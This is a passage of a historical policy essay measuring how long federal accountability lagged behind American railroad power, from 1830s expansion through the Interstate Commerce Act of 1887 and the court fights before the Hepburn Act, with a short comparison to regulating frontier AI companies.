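# How long accountability lagged railroad power, and what that lag implies for frontier AI firms

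## Railroad power, accountability and how a lag is measured

American railroads carried their first regular passengers in 1830. Congress did not create the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate them until 1887, and the ICC had no settled power to fix a rate until 1906. For most of the nineteenth century, the country's biggest companies set prices, ran dangerous workplaces and sold securities with very little federal law to restrain them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have gone back to this history because a few companies are again building something powerful faster than legislatures write rules for it. How useful the comparison is depends partly on the length of the railroad delay, which varies with the start and end dates chosen.

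### The railroads from 1830 to 1910

The United States had 39.8 miles of railroad at the end of 1830, according to a later Census Bureau figure. The network reached about 3,000 miles in 1840 and 30,000 in 1860, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers, United States*. By the start of the Civil War, American mileage exceeded that of Britain, France and the German states combined, according to Cain's *Transportation*. Census officials counted 87,801 miles in mid-1880. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, puts the 1890 figure at 166,000, and Burns, in *Railroads In The 1910s*, gives 240,293 miles for 1910 and a peak of 254,037 in 1916.

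Railroad construction came in bursts. FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, which covers 1831 to 1911, has its highest value in 1887, when companies added 12,876 miles. Congress created the ICC that same year, which suggests that regulation arrived before the industry had settled down.

Governments paid for a good deal of the track. From the 1850s the federal government gave railroad companies land along their routes, which was nearly worthless until the line opened and valuable afterwards. Cain puts the total at 131 million acres from the federal government and 49 million from the states, more land than there is in Texas. The railroads also became very large employers, with roughly 750,000 workers in 1890 and 1,699,000 in 1910, according to *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a 1978 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

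### Why one line into town gave a company power

When they granted the first charters, legislators thought of a railroad as a kind of road. Boyer (2013), in *Understanding ICC Rate Structure Regulation*, points out that the charter of the Boston and Providence line even provided for toll houses and gates, as though anyone with a vehicle could pay and drive on. Canals worked that way, but it proved impractical on rails, so the company that owned the track also ran every train on it. According to *The Transportation Problem Part 2*, a chapter from an old economics textbook, this gives a railroad a monopoly at every point on its line that no other carrier reaches.

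Track is largely a fixed cost, because a mile of it costs much the same to own whether one train uses it or ten. In Boyer's simple model of railroad pricing, track costs $10 for each unit of distance, and moving a unit of freight over that distance costs the railroad another $2. Once the track is built, any rate above $2 helps to pay for it. The railroad will therefore cut its rate nearly to $2 where a river or a rival line competes for the traffic, and recover the cost of the track from captive shippers, whose towns have no other way to send freight out.

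Some difference in rates is unavoidable, because a railroad that charged everybody only the cost of haulage would never pay for its track. American law therefore still lets railroads charge more to customers who depend on them. The US Department of Agriculture calls this differential pricing and notes that Congress also limits the maximum rate for shippers with few alternatives. No such federal limit existed before 1887.

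Boyer's model gives some idea of what a railroad could do if it were free to set its own rates. The network has five producing towns and two cities. When rates just cover all costs, the railroad makes no profit. When it sets every rate to maximize profit, it earns 707 units, while sellers and buyers together lose 1,095. The remaining 388 units are lost because some trade stops. Boyer chose the parameters, and the model has one commodity and no rival carrier, so the size of these gains and losses should not be given much weight.

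The harm came from the pattern of railroad rates as much as from their level. A railroad could ruin a shipper without changing that shipper's rate, by charging a competitor elsewhere less. Boyer cites a 1915 source for the view that whoever set freight rates could make a city grow on empty land or empty an existing one. In 1914 railroads took in about $3 billion in an economy of $38.6 billion, roughly 8 percent, which is a large share but not a dominant one. A town with only one line still depended on that railroad's rates, whatever its share of the national economy.

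State legislatures were badly placed to respond. Brown (2013), in *The 'Railroad Problem' and the Interstate Commerce Act*, observes that the monopolies were often local while the companies were national, so a state could see a monopoly without being able to control the company behind it. The rates a railroad charged in Illinois could ruin an Iowa farmer who shipped to Chicago, and Iowa's legislators had no say in them. Railroads also sought political influence by giving free annual passes to elected officials, newspaper editors and ministers. William Larrabee, a former governor of Iowa, devoted a chapter of his 1893 book to railroads in politics.

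Workers had even less leverage. In a one-railroad town, a brakeman who fell out with the company had to move to work for another railroad. National unions formed between the 1860s and the 1890s, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, they did not gain real economic and political power until the early 1900s. Congress first limited train crews' hours in 1907, to sixteen at a stretch.

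### What counts as accountability

On 26 August 1871 a speeding locomotive ran into a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. The railroad was liable for negligence. Yet investigators concluded, in words Caputo quotes, that "the corporation had broken no existing law". Massachusetts had already had a railroad commission, with expert staff, for two years.

Revere is a useful test of the word. Accountability, as applied to a company, needs a duty, someone able to enforce the duty, and a consequence for breaking it. After Revere there was a consequence of a kind, since the victims had a claim for damages. There was a general duty to take care. But there was no specific rule about running trains for the company to have broken, and so nothing for a public official to enforce before the next wreck. (Caputo uses accountability for a different thing, the control that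 voters and courts have over government agencies.)

Accountability for freight was also partial. A railroad was a common carrier, a business that must carry goods or people for anyone who pays, on reasonable terms. That duty was older than trains. But a farmer who thought a rate unreasonable had to sue the railroad, and courts had little idea what a reasonable rate for a particular railroad would be. The common carrier category also left gaps. Congress later wrote its early railroad safety laws for common carriers only, so those laws did not cover the private lines that served a single industry.

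### The four dates

Because a duty can exist for years before anyone can enforce it, a single "date of regulation" hides most of the story. Four dates do better, and the same four work for each kind of harm:

1. The first well-documented harm.
2. The first state law aimed at it.
3. The first federal statute.
4. The first federal rule that binds in practice. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public body can enforce with penalties, or with orders that take effect without retrying the whole matter.

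A lag is the number of years from the first date to one of the later ones, and it is meaningful only if the later date is specified.

The measured lag depends on whether it ends at the statute or at a binding rule. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that documented harm from freight rates began in 1869, the year Massachusetts set up its commission, the lag to the federal statute of 1887 is 18 years. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had never clearly given the ICC power to set rates, and Congress supplied that power in 1906. The lag to a binding rule is therefore 37 years, about twice as long.

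The "half" is sensitive to the start date. If the count starts in 1859, the two lags become 28 and 47 years. The 19-year gap between the statute and the rule that worked stays the same, because it doesn't depend on when the harm began. Railroads kept expanding during that gap. The yearly figures in FRED for 1888 to 1906 add up to about 73,500 miles of new railroad, nearly the same as the 73,508 miles that Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads* records for the whole country in 1876.

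Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about robots that run on AI, counts a lag as over when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or gets money or other support to the people affected. Public statements and consultations do not count. This is a sensible test of whether a government has begun to respond, and government action on the railroads had met it by 1887 at the latest. But it ends the lag too early to measure when a company had to behave differently.

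### Where the measure is weak

Choosing the first harm requires judgement. Revere was a famous wreck, but similar disasters happened with some frequency, and starting from Revere makes the law look quicker than it was. Starting from the earliest recorded complaint makes it look slower, because people complain about every new business and most complaints do not call for a federal statute. The "well-documented" criterion is meant to fall between the two, though two careful people could still choose dates ten years apart.

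Recorded harm depends on who was counting. Cain notes that the ICC made the first comprehensive national effort to collect transport figures. The 1880 census had tried, but some companies neglected to answer, others had lost their files, and officials had to threaten legal action to get replies. Even track length depends on the source. Cain's table lists 82,146 miles operated in 1880, while the census figure is 87,801.

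The gap is even clearer for deaths. The ICC commissioner C. C. McChord told a meeting of engineers that 188,037 people had died on the railroads in the 24 years the commission's statistics covered, about 7,800 a year. People had been dying on railroads for decades before then, but no federal total includes those deaths. The regulator therefore produced much of the evidence of the harm that justified having it. This makes the harm appear to start later than it did, so lags look shorter than they were.

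Changes in reporting rules can also make counts from different years hard to compare. The ICC's accident bulletins show 57,926 employees injured in 1909, but the Office of Technology Assessment's table leaves the next two years blank because the rules changed in 1910. Deaths are harder to redefine than injuries, which is a reason to trust death counts more.

### The pacing problem and the AI companies

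The "pacing problem" is the tendency of law to trail technology. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) credits Gary Marchant's 2011 work for the idea and attributes the problem to the gap between fast-moving company laboratories and slow-moving politicians and officials. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies in question.) Liu pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and hardest once the effects are plain and everyone depends on it. The railroads fit this pattern rather well. In the 1830s legislators could still write toll gates into a charter, but by the 1870s towns had grown up around lines that one company controlled.

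The pacing problem, however, explains less of the lag than it seems to. By 1887 the railroad was more than fifty years old, and Congress understood the basic technology. Even Caputo, who argues that technology outruns government, concedes that the ICC came out of decades of farmers' campaigning, state laws and fights inside the parties. Safety equipment fits the explanation even less well, because the law lagged behind a remedy that already existed. Better brakes and signals were available by 1879, but railroads adopted them everywhere only later, in part because federal law made them. Slow understanding and a lack of votes can both produce a lag, and the four dates don't show which one did.

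A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These models are software trained on enormous amounts of data, and a single model can write code, answer questions or carry out tasks in settings its makers never tested. People compare these firms with railroads because they spend heavily before the first sale, there are few of them, and other businesses come to rely on a service they do not control. Hadfield and Clark think the difficulty goes beyond delay, since ordinary statutes and regulations are poor tools for controlling software whose behaviour its own designers cannot fully predict. Locomotives did not pose this problem. Caputo's railroad comparison concerns how government agencies should use AI, so it only indirectly supports the comparison with AI firms.

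Applying the four dates to these companies raises two difficulties that the railroads did not. The dates do not account for foreign law, and the European Union's AI Act already binds American firms that sell there. Also, as of December 2026 Congress has passed no binding statute on frontier AI, so the third and fourth dates are still blank. Any federal lag for AI is therefore a minimum that grows every year, and comparing it with the completed railroad lags without saying so would make accountability for AI look quick.

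## Freight rates: from farmers' complaints to the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

A dispute over two carloads of freight shows what people wanted the law to stop. The U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, decided in October 1886. The railroad charged one firm $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, or 15 cents per hundred pounds. On the same day it charged two shippers at Gilman, Illinois, $65, or 25 cents per hundred pounds, for a carload of the same weight and class. The Gilman rate was two-thirds higher, although Gilman was on the same railroad and 86 miles nearer to New York. The company admitted these figures.

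### Why the nearer town paid more

Rate discrimination means charging different customers or places different prices for similar transport. Some of it reflects cost. The historian Noam Maggor (2024), in *Escaping the Periphery*, notes that much of the expense lay in loading and unloading, which cost the same however far the train went. That can justify a lower rate per mile from Peoria than from Gilman, but not a lower total charge, because freight from Peoria travelled the same route as freight from Gilman plus another 86 miles.

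The rest probably came from competition. The justices did not explain why Peoria got the lower rate, but Peoria is on the Illinois River. A railroad had reason to charge less where boats could carry the freight and to make up the difference elsewhere, as in Boyer's model.

Arthur Hadley, a Yale professor whom railroad managers admired, thought this arrangement also helped towns like Gilman. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose a freight car costs $50 to run. The nearer town can fill half of it and will pay $30. The farther town can fill the other half but will pay no more than $22, because it can ship by boat. Together they bring in $52, and the car runs. If a law forbids the railroad to charge the nearer town more, the railroad can raise the farther town's rate to $30, but that town will then ship by boat, leaving only the nearer town's $30. Or it can cut the nearer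 town's rate to $22 and take in $44. Neither amount covers the cost of the car, so the nearer town loses its service.

This works only if $22 is the most the farther town will pay. Alpheus Stickney, a Minnesota railroad man, thought competitive rates were often too low. He wanted legislatures to cut the high rates and leave companies free to raise the low ones. If two railroads had pushed the farther town's rate down to $22 in a price war, both could put it back up to $30, and the law would not harm the nearer town. Both situations surely existed, but an official could not tell them apart without figures that only the railroad had.

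### Rebates and pools

A rebate was a secret refund to a favoured shipper. Suppose two corn dealers in Gilman both pay 25 cents per hundred pounds, and the railroad later refunds one of them 5 cents of that, or $13 on a 26,000-pound carload. If $13 is more than the usual profit on a carload, the favoured dealer can outbid the other for every farmer's crop, and the other may never find out why. The railroad gains too, since it keeps a large customer without lowering the rate for everyone else. In an early report, held in reprint by the National Library of New Zealand, the ICC called secret rebates "exceedingly common" before the act of 1887.

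Railroads also used price to keep customers from using competitors. The Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce, chaired by Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois, quoted New York's railroad commission on the complaints it received in 1884. Most complaints of discrimination between persons came from shippers whom a railroad had threatened with higher rates than their neighbours paid if they sent any goods by another line or canal.

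A pool was an agreement among competing railroads to share traffic or revenue and so keep rates up. Suppose two railroads agree to split the freight between two cities equally, and one carries 60 of 100 carloads. It pays the other the revenue from the extra 10, usually minus an allowance for the cost of hauling them. Neither railroad has much reason to cut its rate, because it can't keep the money from the traffic it wins.

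Pools could override their own members. John Kernan, who chaired the New York commission, told Cullom's committee about a complaint by the firm Foster & Thomson against the New York Central. The city's grain trade supported the commission's decision, and the railroad admitted that it would gain by complying, but the pool refused to let it comply and the railroad obeyed.

The railroads argued that pools kept rates steady and stopped secret rebates. The argument has some merit, since a railroad that can't profit from extra traffic has little reason to bribe a shipper for it. Kernan was willing to grant these benefits for the sake of argument, but he objected that a pool decided what counted as a fair rate when it was itself a party to the dispute.

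### Why shippers did not sue

In principle, a shipper could already challenge an unreasonable rate in court. Georgia's railroad commission gave the example of a package with a freight charge of $1.50 when a fair charge was $1. The customer had to pay the $1.50, then hire lawyers and expert witnesses to sue for 50 cents. Winning settled only that charge, and the customer had to sue again over the next overcharge. The railroad had reason to fight the suit because it collected the same 50 cents thousands of times over. The commissioners could not recall any citizen in the state's history suing to enforce this right.

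### Publicity in Massachusetts, maximum rates in Illinois

Massachusetts set up its railroad commission in 1869, and Charles Francis Adams Jr. soon became its best-known member. The commission could do little more about rates than investigate and publish its opinion, though it had firmer powers over safety matters such as crossings. Adams called it "a species of lens" that focused scattered public opinion on a company.

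The method seems to have worked. In 1871 the legislature passed a short-haul law, which forbade a railroad to charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one in the same direction. In 1882 the commission told a railroad that it was breaking this law, and the company lowered its rates, which cost it $37,000 a year. The law covered only goods that started from the same station, so it would not have helped Gilman. Cullom's committee inquired about the commission and heard "not a whisper of complaint." It credited this success to the legislature, which backed the commissioners and could always pass a harsher law.

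The Granger laws of the early 1870s took their name from the Grange, a farmers' society, formally the Patrons of Husbandry, that campaigned against the railroads. In Illinois, the 1870 constitution told legislators to set reasonable maximum rates. They created a commission in 1871 and at first banned all rate discrimination. The state's supreme court struck down the ban because it did not distinguish unjust discrimination from other kinds and gave companies no chance to justify their rates.

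The legislature tried again in 1873 with an act that required the commission to draw up a schedule of maximum rates for each railroad. Courts had to presume that those rates were reasonable, which shifted the burden of proof from the customer to any railroad that charged more. Fines started at $1,000 and reached $25,000 for repeat offenders, and an overcharged customer could recover triple damages. The railroads rejected the schedules, and the lawsuits went on until 1880.

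### *Munn v. Illinois*

The decisive case, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), was about grain storage. Illinois had also limited what Chicago warehouses could charge, to two cents a bushel for the first thirty days according to a brief reproduced by Lone Dissent. The owners argued that no legislature could set the price of a private service. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that someone who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it, including control of prices. If legislators abused the power, the Court added, "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

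The Court upheld railroad rate laws from several states on the same reasoning. In the Wisconsin case it went further, saying that until Congress acted, the state could regulate fares for its own people, even if this indirectly affected people elsewhere.

### Why some states retreated

By then Wisconsin had repealed the law that the Court upheld, giving up its maximum rates in 1876. Iowa gave up its own in 1878 and set up an advisory commission more like the one in Massachusetts.

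The railroads had fought both laws hard. Alexander Mitchell, president of the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul, wrote to Wisconsin's governor that his company would disregard the state's rates. He also warned that states that meddled would lose their reputation "in money centres". This was a serious threat because western states could not afford to build railroads and relied on investors in New York and London. It is hard to say how far the threat explains the repeals. Railroad building slumped after the financial panic of 1873 in states with and without Granger laws, and the slump made the laws easy to blame.

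Fixed rates also caused problems. The Illinois Central wanted to haul 500 tons of coal a day to Chicago at a special low rate, to win a customer away from Indiana mines. The state's commissioners had no discretion to allow the rate, so the customer bought elsewhere. The commissioners put the lost trade at nearly half a million dollars, apparently per year. New York's commission studied rate-fixing laws and recommended against them.

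Illinois kept its law, but after 1877 its commissioners enforced it gently. They heard complaints informally, much as Massachusetts did, and the railroads usually settled. All the railroads accepted the 1881 schedule, which was about 30 percent below that of 1874. Cullom's committee gave the commission only part of the credit for the drop, since rates had been falling anyway. But it thought the law had lowered rates in places served by a single railroad, where shippers had no other protection.

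### The Reagan bills and the Cullom report

John Reagan of Texas led the campaign in Congress for a federal law. The House passed Reagan bills in 1878 and January 1885, but neither became law. Albert Fink, the commissioner who ran the pool of the main lines between the Midwest and the Atlantic, opposed one version in January 1880. He opened his *Argument Before the Committee of Commerce* by telling the House committee that nobody could treat such a complicated subject properly in a short time. Reagan wanted flat prohibitions, including a ban on pools, that people could enforce in the ordinary courts, while Cullom and most of the Senate wanted an expert commission.

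In March 1885 the Senate told Cullom and four colleagues to investigate. With one clerk, they held hearings in several cities, and on 18 January 1886 they reported a long list of complaints, many of them about discrimination and secrecy. The committee thought that Congress could not sensibly fix rates by statute. It recommended that railroads publish their rates and that a national commission enforce the rules. Its main argument was that the railroad decided any dispute with a shipper over rates, and no railroad official, however fair, should judge his own company's case.

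The committee also thought that the states could not do the job. Figures it collected from the Southern Pacific show why. In 1884, freight that started in California and left the state weighed only about a seventh as much as freight that stayed inside it. Interstate freight earned $8.4 million, and local freight $5.3 million.

### What the Wabash decision took away

Illinois had sued the Wabash railroad under the state's 1873 act. The Illinois courts accepted that the state could not regulate commerce in New York. But they reasoned that a single price for the whole trip covered every mile of it, so the Gilman shippers had also overpaid for the 23 miles inside Illinois.

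On 25 October 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that a journey from Illinois to New York was one voyage and counted as interstate commerce along its whole length, so only Congress could regulate its price. He reasoned that long-distance trade might become unworkable if every state on the route set its own rules. Illinois could still regulate prices for trips that began and ended in the state, such as Chicago to Alton.

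Miller had been in the *Munn* majority. He admitted that the Court's earlier language could support Illinois, but said that the justices had given the interstate question little attention. The three dissenters, who included the Chief Justice, thought the question settled. They agreed that Congress could take over whenever it liked, but did not see why a power it had not used should stop a state from acting. The decision meant that no state or federal statute governed what a Gilman shipper paid to reach New York until the federal act took effect in April 1887.

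### Was Wabash the trigger?

The dates only loosely fit the usual account, given for example in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (2006), that Congress acted after the Court had barred states from regulating interstate rates. Both houses had passed bills before the decision. According to the legislative history printed with the U.S. Congress' *Interstate Commerce Act*, the Senate passed Cullom's bill on 12 May 1886 by 47 votes to 4, and the House passed Reagan's version on 30 July by 192 to 41. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* gives a total of over 150 bills in nearly twenty years. Nine months before the Court ruled, Cullom's committee had already written that states had no power to regulate interstate commerce.

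Wabash didn't win over many opponents either. The Senate passed the final compromise 43 to 15, so opposition there had grown, and the House passed it 219 to 41. The decision probably changed the consequences of another deadlock. When the two houses had disagreed before, they had let the matter drop and the states had kept regulating. After October 1886, dropping it meant leaving interstate rates to the railroads. The conference committee reported on 15 December, seven weeks after the decision. A federal law was coming anyway, and the decision may have brought it forward by a session or two.

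### What the act required

President Cleveland signed the act on 4 February 1887, and it took effect on 5 April. Its first section required every charge for interstate carriage to be "reasonable and just", which restated the old duty of a common carrier. States continued to regulate traffic wholly within their borders.

Sections 2 to 5 dealt with the farmers' complaints more or less one at a time. Section 2 banned rebates and any other device for charging one person more than another for a like service. Section 3 banned undue preference for any person, company, place or type of traffic. Section 4, the short-haul rule, banned charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, if the circumstances were "substantially similar". On its face this would have covered Gilman and Peoria, though the ICC could grant exceptions. Section 5 banned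 pools, which railroads said they used to prevent secret rebates, and made each day of a pool a separate offence.

Section 6 put the committee's idea of publicity into law. Railroads had to print their rates, keep copies at every station and file them with the ICC. They had to give ten days' notice before raising a rate, though not before cutting one, and could not legally charge anything other than the published rate.

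The rest of the act was about enforcement. An injured shipper could complain to the ICC or sue for damages and a lawyer's fee, and a wilful violation was a crime with a fine of up to $5,000. The ICC had five members, no more than three from one party, and none of them could own railroad stock. It could demand documents and witnesses, investigate on its own initiative and order a railroad to stop violating the act. But if the railroad ignored the order, the ICC had to ask a federal court to enforce it, and no section clearly gave the ICC the power to set rates. Those two weaknesses were a large part of why the act achieved so little in its first two decades.

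The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* describes the ICC as unique in 1887 and a model for many later agencies. The commission's first chairman, the former Michigan judge Thomas Cooley, gave up another post to join it. He had been the court-appointed receiver of part of the Wabash system, according to Railway Age's *Light on the Law*, published in 1887.

### Were the rate laws industrial policy?

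Maggor reads these laws as industrial policy, a deliberate attempt by government to steer what an economy produces, while most histories treat them as a fight over who paid whom. Low long-haul rates and high short-haul rates made it cheap to ship western grain east and eastern goods west, but expensive to move the coal and timber a local factory would need between two towns in Iowa. A short-haul law favored local shipping and the factories that depended on it.

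The evidence about motives is good. S. J. Loughran, a Des Moines machinist, told Cullom's committee that manufacturers in states further east could send goods to almost any point in Iowa for less than an Iowa firm paid to ship within the state. William Dean, a St. Paul trader, was willing to accept higher rates on grain going east if that brought factories nearer to the fields. Maggor also points out that Congress adopted section 4 although the committee had favoured different rates for different distances. Not all western businesses agreed with these witnesses. Minneapolis's Board of Trade sent Congress a protest against the bill just before it passed.

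It is harder to show that the policy worked. In *Developmental Tracks* (Phenomenal World, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, Maggor notes that Midwestern manufacturing employment rose from roughly 125,000 in 1860 to over 1.1 million in 1900. That growth started a decade before the first Granger law, in a region with coal, good farmland and a fast-growing population, so it isn't clear how much of it the rate laws caused. The federal rule was also weak from the start. Railway Age recorded that by 23 April 1887, less than three weeks after the act took effect, the ICC had suspended section 4 for a group of southern railroads and for the transcontinental lines. Maggor's account of the states pressing on despite railroad resistance fits Illinois better than Wisconsin or Iowa. The argument, if it holds, is strongest for traffic inside states like Illinois, whose commissions had real power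 over local rates.

### The four dates for freight rates

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First well-documented harm | 1869 | Massachusetts creates a permanent commission |
| First state law | 1871 | Illinois and Massachusetts restrict rate discrimination |
| First federal statute | 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act |
| First binding federal rule | 1906 | Congress gives the ICC power to set maximum rates |

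The first date, 1869, is the least certain because it marks when a government created a standing body to hear the complaints, and the harm was older. Counting from that year, the lag was 2 years to a state law, 18 to a federal statute and 37 to a federal rule that bound the railroads in practice.

The lag also depended on where the freight was going. A farmer shipping between Illinois towns had an enforceable maximum rate by about 1880, when the lawsuits over the schedules ended. That is a lag of 11 years. A neighbour shipping corn to New York on the same railroad did not have one until 1906.

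## Why the 1887 act did not bind, and what drove the reforms of 1903 to 1910

Railroads obeyed the Interstate Commerce Act at first. In 1888 the ICC reported that they had "conformed promptly" to its orders, though companies in the South and West were moving more slowly, according to Ripley's *Railroads* (1912). Between the Midwest and the Atlantic, companies cut many local rates so that a short trip no longer cost more than a long one. But Ripley, a Harvard economist who supported public control of transport and had met shippers and business groups around the country for a federal inquiry in 1900 and 1901, titled his chapter on 1887 to 1905 "Emasculation of the Law". Over those years the railroads learned that a company faced few consequences for refusing to comply.

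### What happened when a railroad refused

When a railroad ignored an order, the ICC could petition a federal circuit court, where a judge sitting without a jury could command the company to obey. Until the judge did so, the railroad could keep charging the old rate, and it owed no penalty for ignoring the commission.

Under the act, judges had to treat the ICC's findings as prima facie evidence, so a finding stood until someone rebutted it. Thomas Merrill argues in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* (2011) that this rule worked against the commission. Because railroads could rebut the findings, judges let them bring new evidence, and often ended up deciding a different case from the one the commissioners had heard. Railroads therefore had little reason to show the commission their best evidence. In 1896 the Supreme Court criticised a group of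 railroads for holding evidence back, but it didn't stop the practice.

A shipper could not avoid the delay by going straight to a judge, because the Court required these complaints to start at the commission. The average case took four years to reach a final judgment, a figure Merrill takes from the political scientist Stephen Skowronek.

Merrill's footnotes slightly qualify this account. In 1900 and 1901 the Supreme Court told lower courts not to investigate the facts from scratch, and to send a case back to the ICC if the commission had made a legal error. That protected the commission's role but also gave a determined railroad another round of hearings.

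### The grain dealer who would not answer

Prosecutors needed witnesses to prove a secret rebate. In November 1890 a federal grand jury in Chicago was investigating several railroads and called Charles Counselman, a grain dealer who bought corn in Kansas and Nebraska. According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Counselman v. Hitchcock*, he testified that, to his knowledge, he had not paid less than the published rate on the line run by Alpheus Stickney. When asked the same about the Rock Island and the Burlington, he declined to answer on the ground that he might incriminate himself. A judge fined him $500 and ordered the marshal to hold him until he answered.

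On 11 January 1892 the Supreme Court ruled that only absolute immunity from prosecution would justify forcing Counselman to testify. The government had argued that a statute of 1868 already protected him, because it barred federal courts from using a witness's testimony against him in a criminal case. The Court found this protection too narrow, because prosecutors could still use what he told them to find other evidence and convict him with that.

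The ruling severely weakened enforcement against rebates, because usually only the people who paid and received a rebate knew about it, and all of them could now refuse to discuss it. Congress responded in February 1893 with a law that gave full immunity to anyone who testified about a transaction before the commission. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Brown v. Walker* in 1896, by five votes to four. But every witness the government forced to speak about a rebate then escaped punishment for it.

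### The Maximum Rate case

The ICC could declare an existing rate unreasonable, so the commissioners inferred that they could also name the reasonable rate and require the railroad to charge no more. In May 1894 they did so after complaints from the Freight Bureau of the Cincinnati Chamber of Commerce and its counterpart in Chicago. Their order covered more than twenty companies and set maximum rates for six classes of freight from those two cities to eight southern towns, including Atlanta and Birmingham. The companies did not comply, and a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the commission's suit.

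In May 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC had no power to set future rates. Justice David Brewer reasoned that judging whether a past charge was reasonable is work for a court, while prescribing future charges is lawmaking. Congress could give a commission that power, but only in clear words. Brewer quoted statutes and constitutional provisions from eleven states, including Illinois, as examples of clear wording, and the federal act contained nothing similar.

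Brewer also pointed out that the act let a railroad change its own published rates at short notice. He thought it would be absurd for a court to order a railroad to follow the commission's rate if the railroad could lawfully change that rate ten days later. He argued that if the commission could bind twenty companies with one order, it could reset every interstate rate in the country on its own initiative, and that Congress would not have granted so much power by implication. He also found a decision from July 1887, the commission's first year, in which the commissioners had denied having power to make rates generally.

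George Edmunds, who was a senator from Vermont when the Senate passed the act, made the best reply in a brief for the ICC in another case that reached the Court that spring. Suppose a railroad charges $1 and admits that 50 cents would be reasonable. If the commission may only forbid the $1 rate, the railroad can drop to 99 cents and keep overcharging by 49 cents until somebody files a new complaint. At four years a case and one cent a cut, the railroad would take two hundred years to reach 50 cents.

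Brewer probably had the better reading of the text, but Edmunds was right about the consequences. Congress could have settled the matter by copying a sentence from the Illinois statute, yet it took nine years to pass anything similar.

### Troy, Alabama, and the short-haul rule

Troy was a small Alabama town on two railroads, and Montgomery was a much larger city 52 miles farther along one of them. In June 1892 Troy's Board of Trade complained to the ICC that freight to or from Troy cost more than freight carried the longer distance through Troy to or from Montgomery. Phosphate rock, used for fertiliser, cost $3.22 a ton to ship to Troy and $3.00 to Montgomery. Cotton bound for the Atlantic ports cost 47 cents per hundred pounds to ship from Troy and 40 cents from Montgomery. These figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway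 Company* (November 1897).

The short-haul rule banned this only if the two trips took place under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The commission ruled for Troy in August 1893. The railroads ignored the order, and the ICC sued. The railroads then brought new testimony, and two courts found that circumstances in Montgomery were different. Several railroads competed for the city's much larger trade. Montgomery also stood on the Alabama River. Boats carried little of its freight by then, but they had taken some when rail rates were higher, and they would come back if the railroads raised their prices.

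This case resembles that of Gilman and Peoria, though it involves a different river. The commission accepted that competition from boats could excuse a railroad, but it had tried to stop railroads from using competition among themselves as an excuse unless they first got its permission. The Supreme Court held that any competition that really affected rates could count, and that a railroad could decide for itself whether the circumstances differed and wait for someone to challenge it.

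The ICC's argument here was weaker because its own chairman, Thomas Cooley, had written in 1887 that a railroad must judge such questions for itself, at the risk of being wrong. Justice George Shiras quoted him at length. Shiras insisted that competition would not excuse every difference in rates. But competition was the usual reason for the lower long-distance rate, so once it could serve as an excuse, the rule had most force where railroads had little reason to break it.

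Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, wrote that the decision, taken with the others, went far to make the ICC "a useless body for all practical purposes". He said it could still make reports and issue protests, but judges had taken away its power to do anything effective.

Harlan's verdict was a little too strong, because the commission could still collect information, demand that railroads publish their rates and condemn past charges. The Court had also read the ban on personal favours strictly in *Wight v. United States*, earlier in 1897, when it refused to let competition between railroads excuse charging two shippers on the same line different prices. But shippers seem to have agreed with Harlan about the commission's other powers, because Ripley describes dwindling complaints to it in these years.

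### Did the railroads win fifteen cases out of sixteen?

Accounts of this period often say that by 1905 the railroads had won fifteen of the sixteen ICC cases that reached the Supreme Court. The number is roughly right for one kind of case, but accounts differ on which cases they count.

One online history, *The Interstate Commerce Act*, says the Supreme Court upheld the railroads' appeals in all but one of sixteen cases on rate rulings. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Commission* says the agency lost fifteen of its first sixteen lawsuits against railroads, but does not say which court decided them. An encyclopedia entry on the Maximum Rate case, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, lists one successful ICC appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. These figures may all come from one tally, but they are different claims.

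Some of the details are also wrong. The railroads did not bring all the appeals; the commission appealed the Troy case after losing in both lower courts. Landry and Stone, in *The Trans-Missouri Case*, name *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897) as the single exception in the first decade. The government won that case, but it was an antitrust suit against a group of railroads that set rates together, not a review of an ICC order.

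The Social Circle case of 1896 is a better candidate for the exception. The Court left in place the part of an ICC order that dealt with the short-haul rule and rejected the part that set a rate to Atlanta, so the commission won half of it. The ICC also won at least two cases that had nothing to do with setting rates, in 1894 and 1904, when the Court agreed that judges could make witnesses cooperate with the commission's investigations.

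So the count is a fair record of the commission's rate orders, provided that a partial win counts as the sixteenth case, but not of all its litigation. Its origin is less certain, though the usual cut-off of 1905 suggests that someone compiled it for that year's fight over rate legislation. Ripley was already re-examining the commission's court record in 1912.

### Three laws and a change of mind

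By the end of 1897 the weaknesses of the act were public knowledge. Congress and the Court took until 1912 to deal with them.

| Weakness | Repair | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Rebates were hard to prove, and prosecutors could not charge the railroad itself | Elkins Act | 1903 |
| The ICC could not set a future rate | Hepburn Act | 1906 |
| An ICC order had no force until a court enforced it | Hepburn Act | 1906 |
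| Judges reconsidered the facts for themselves | Supreme Court decisions | 1907 to 1912 |
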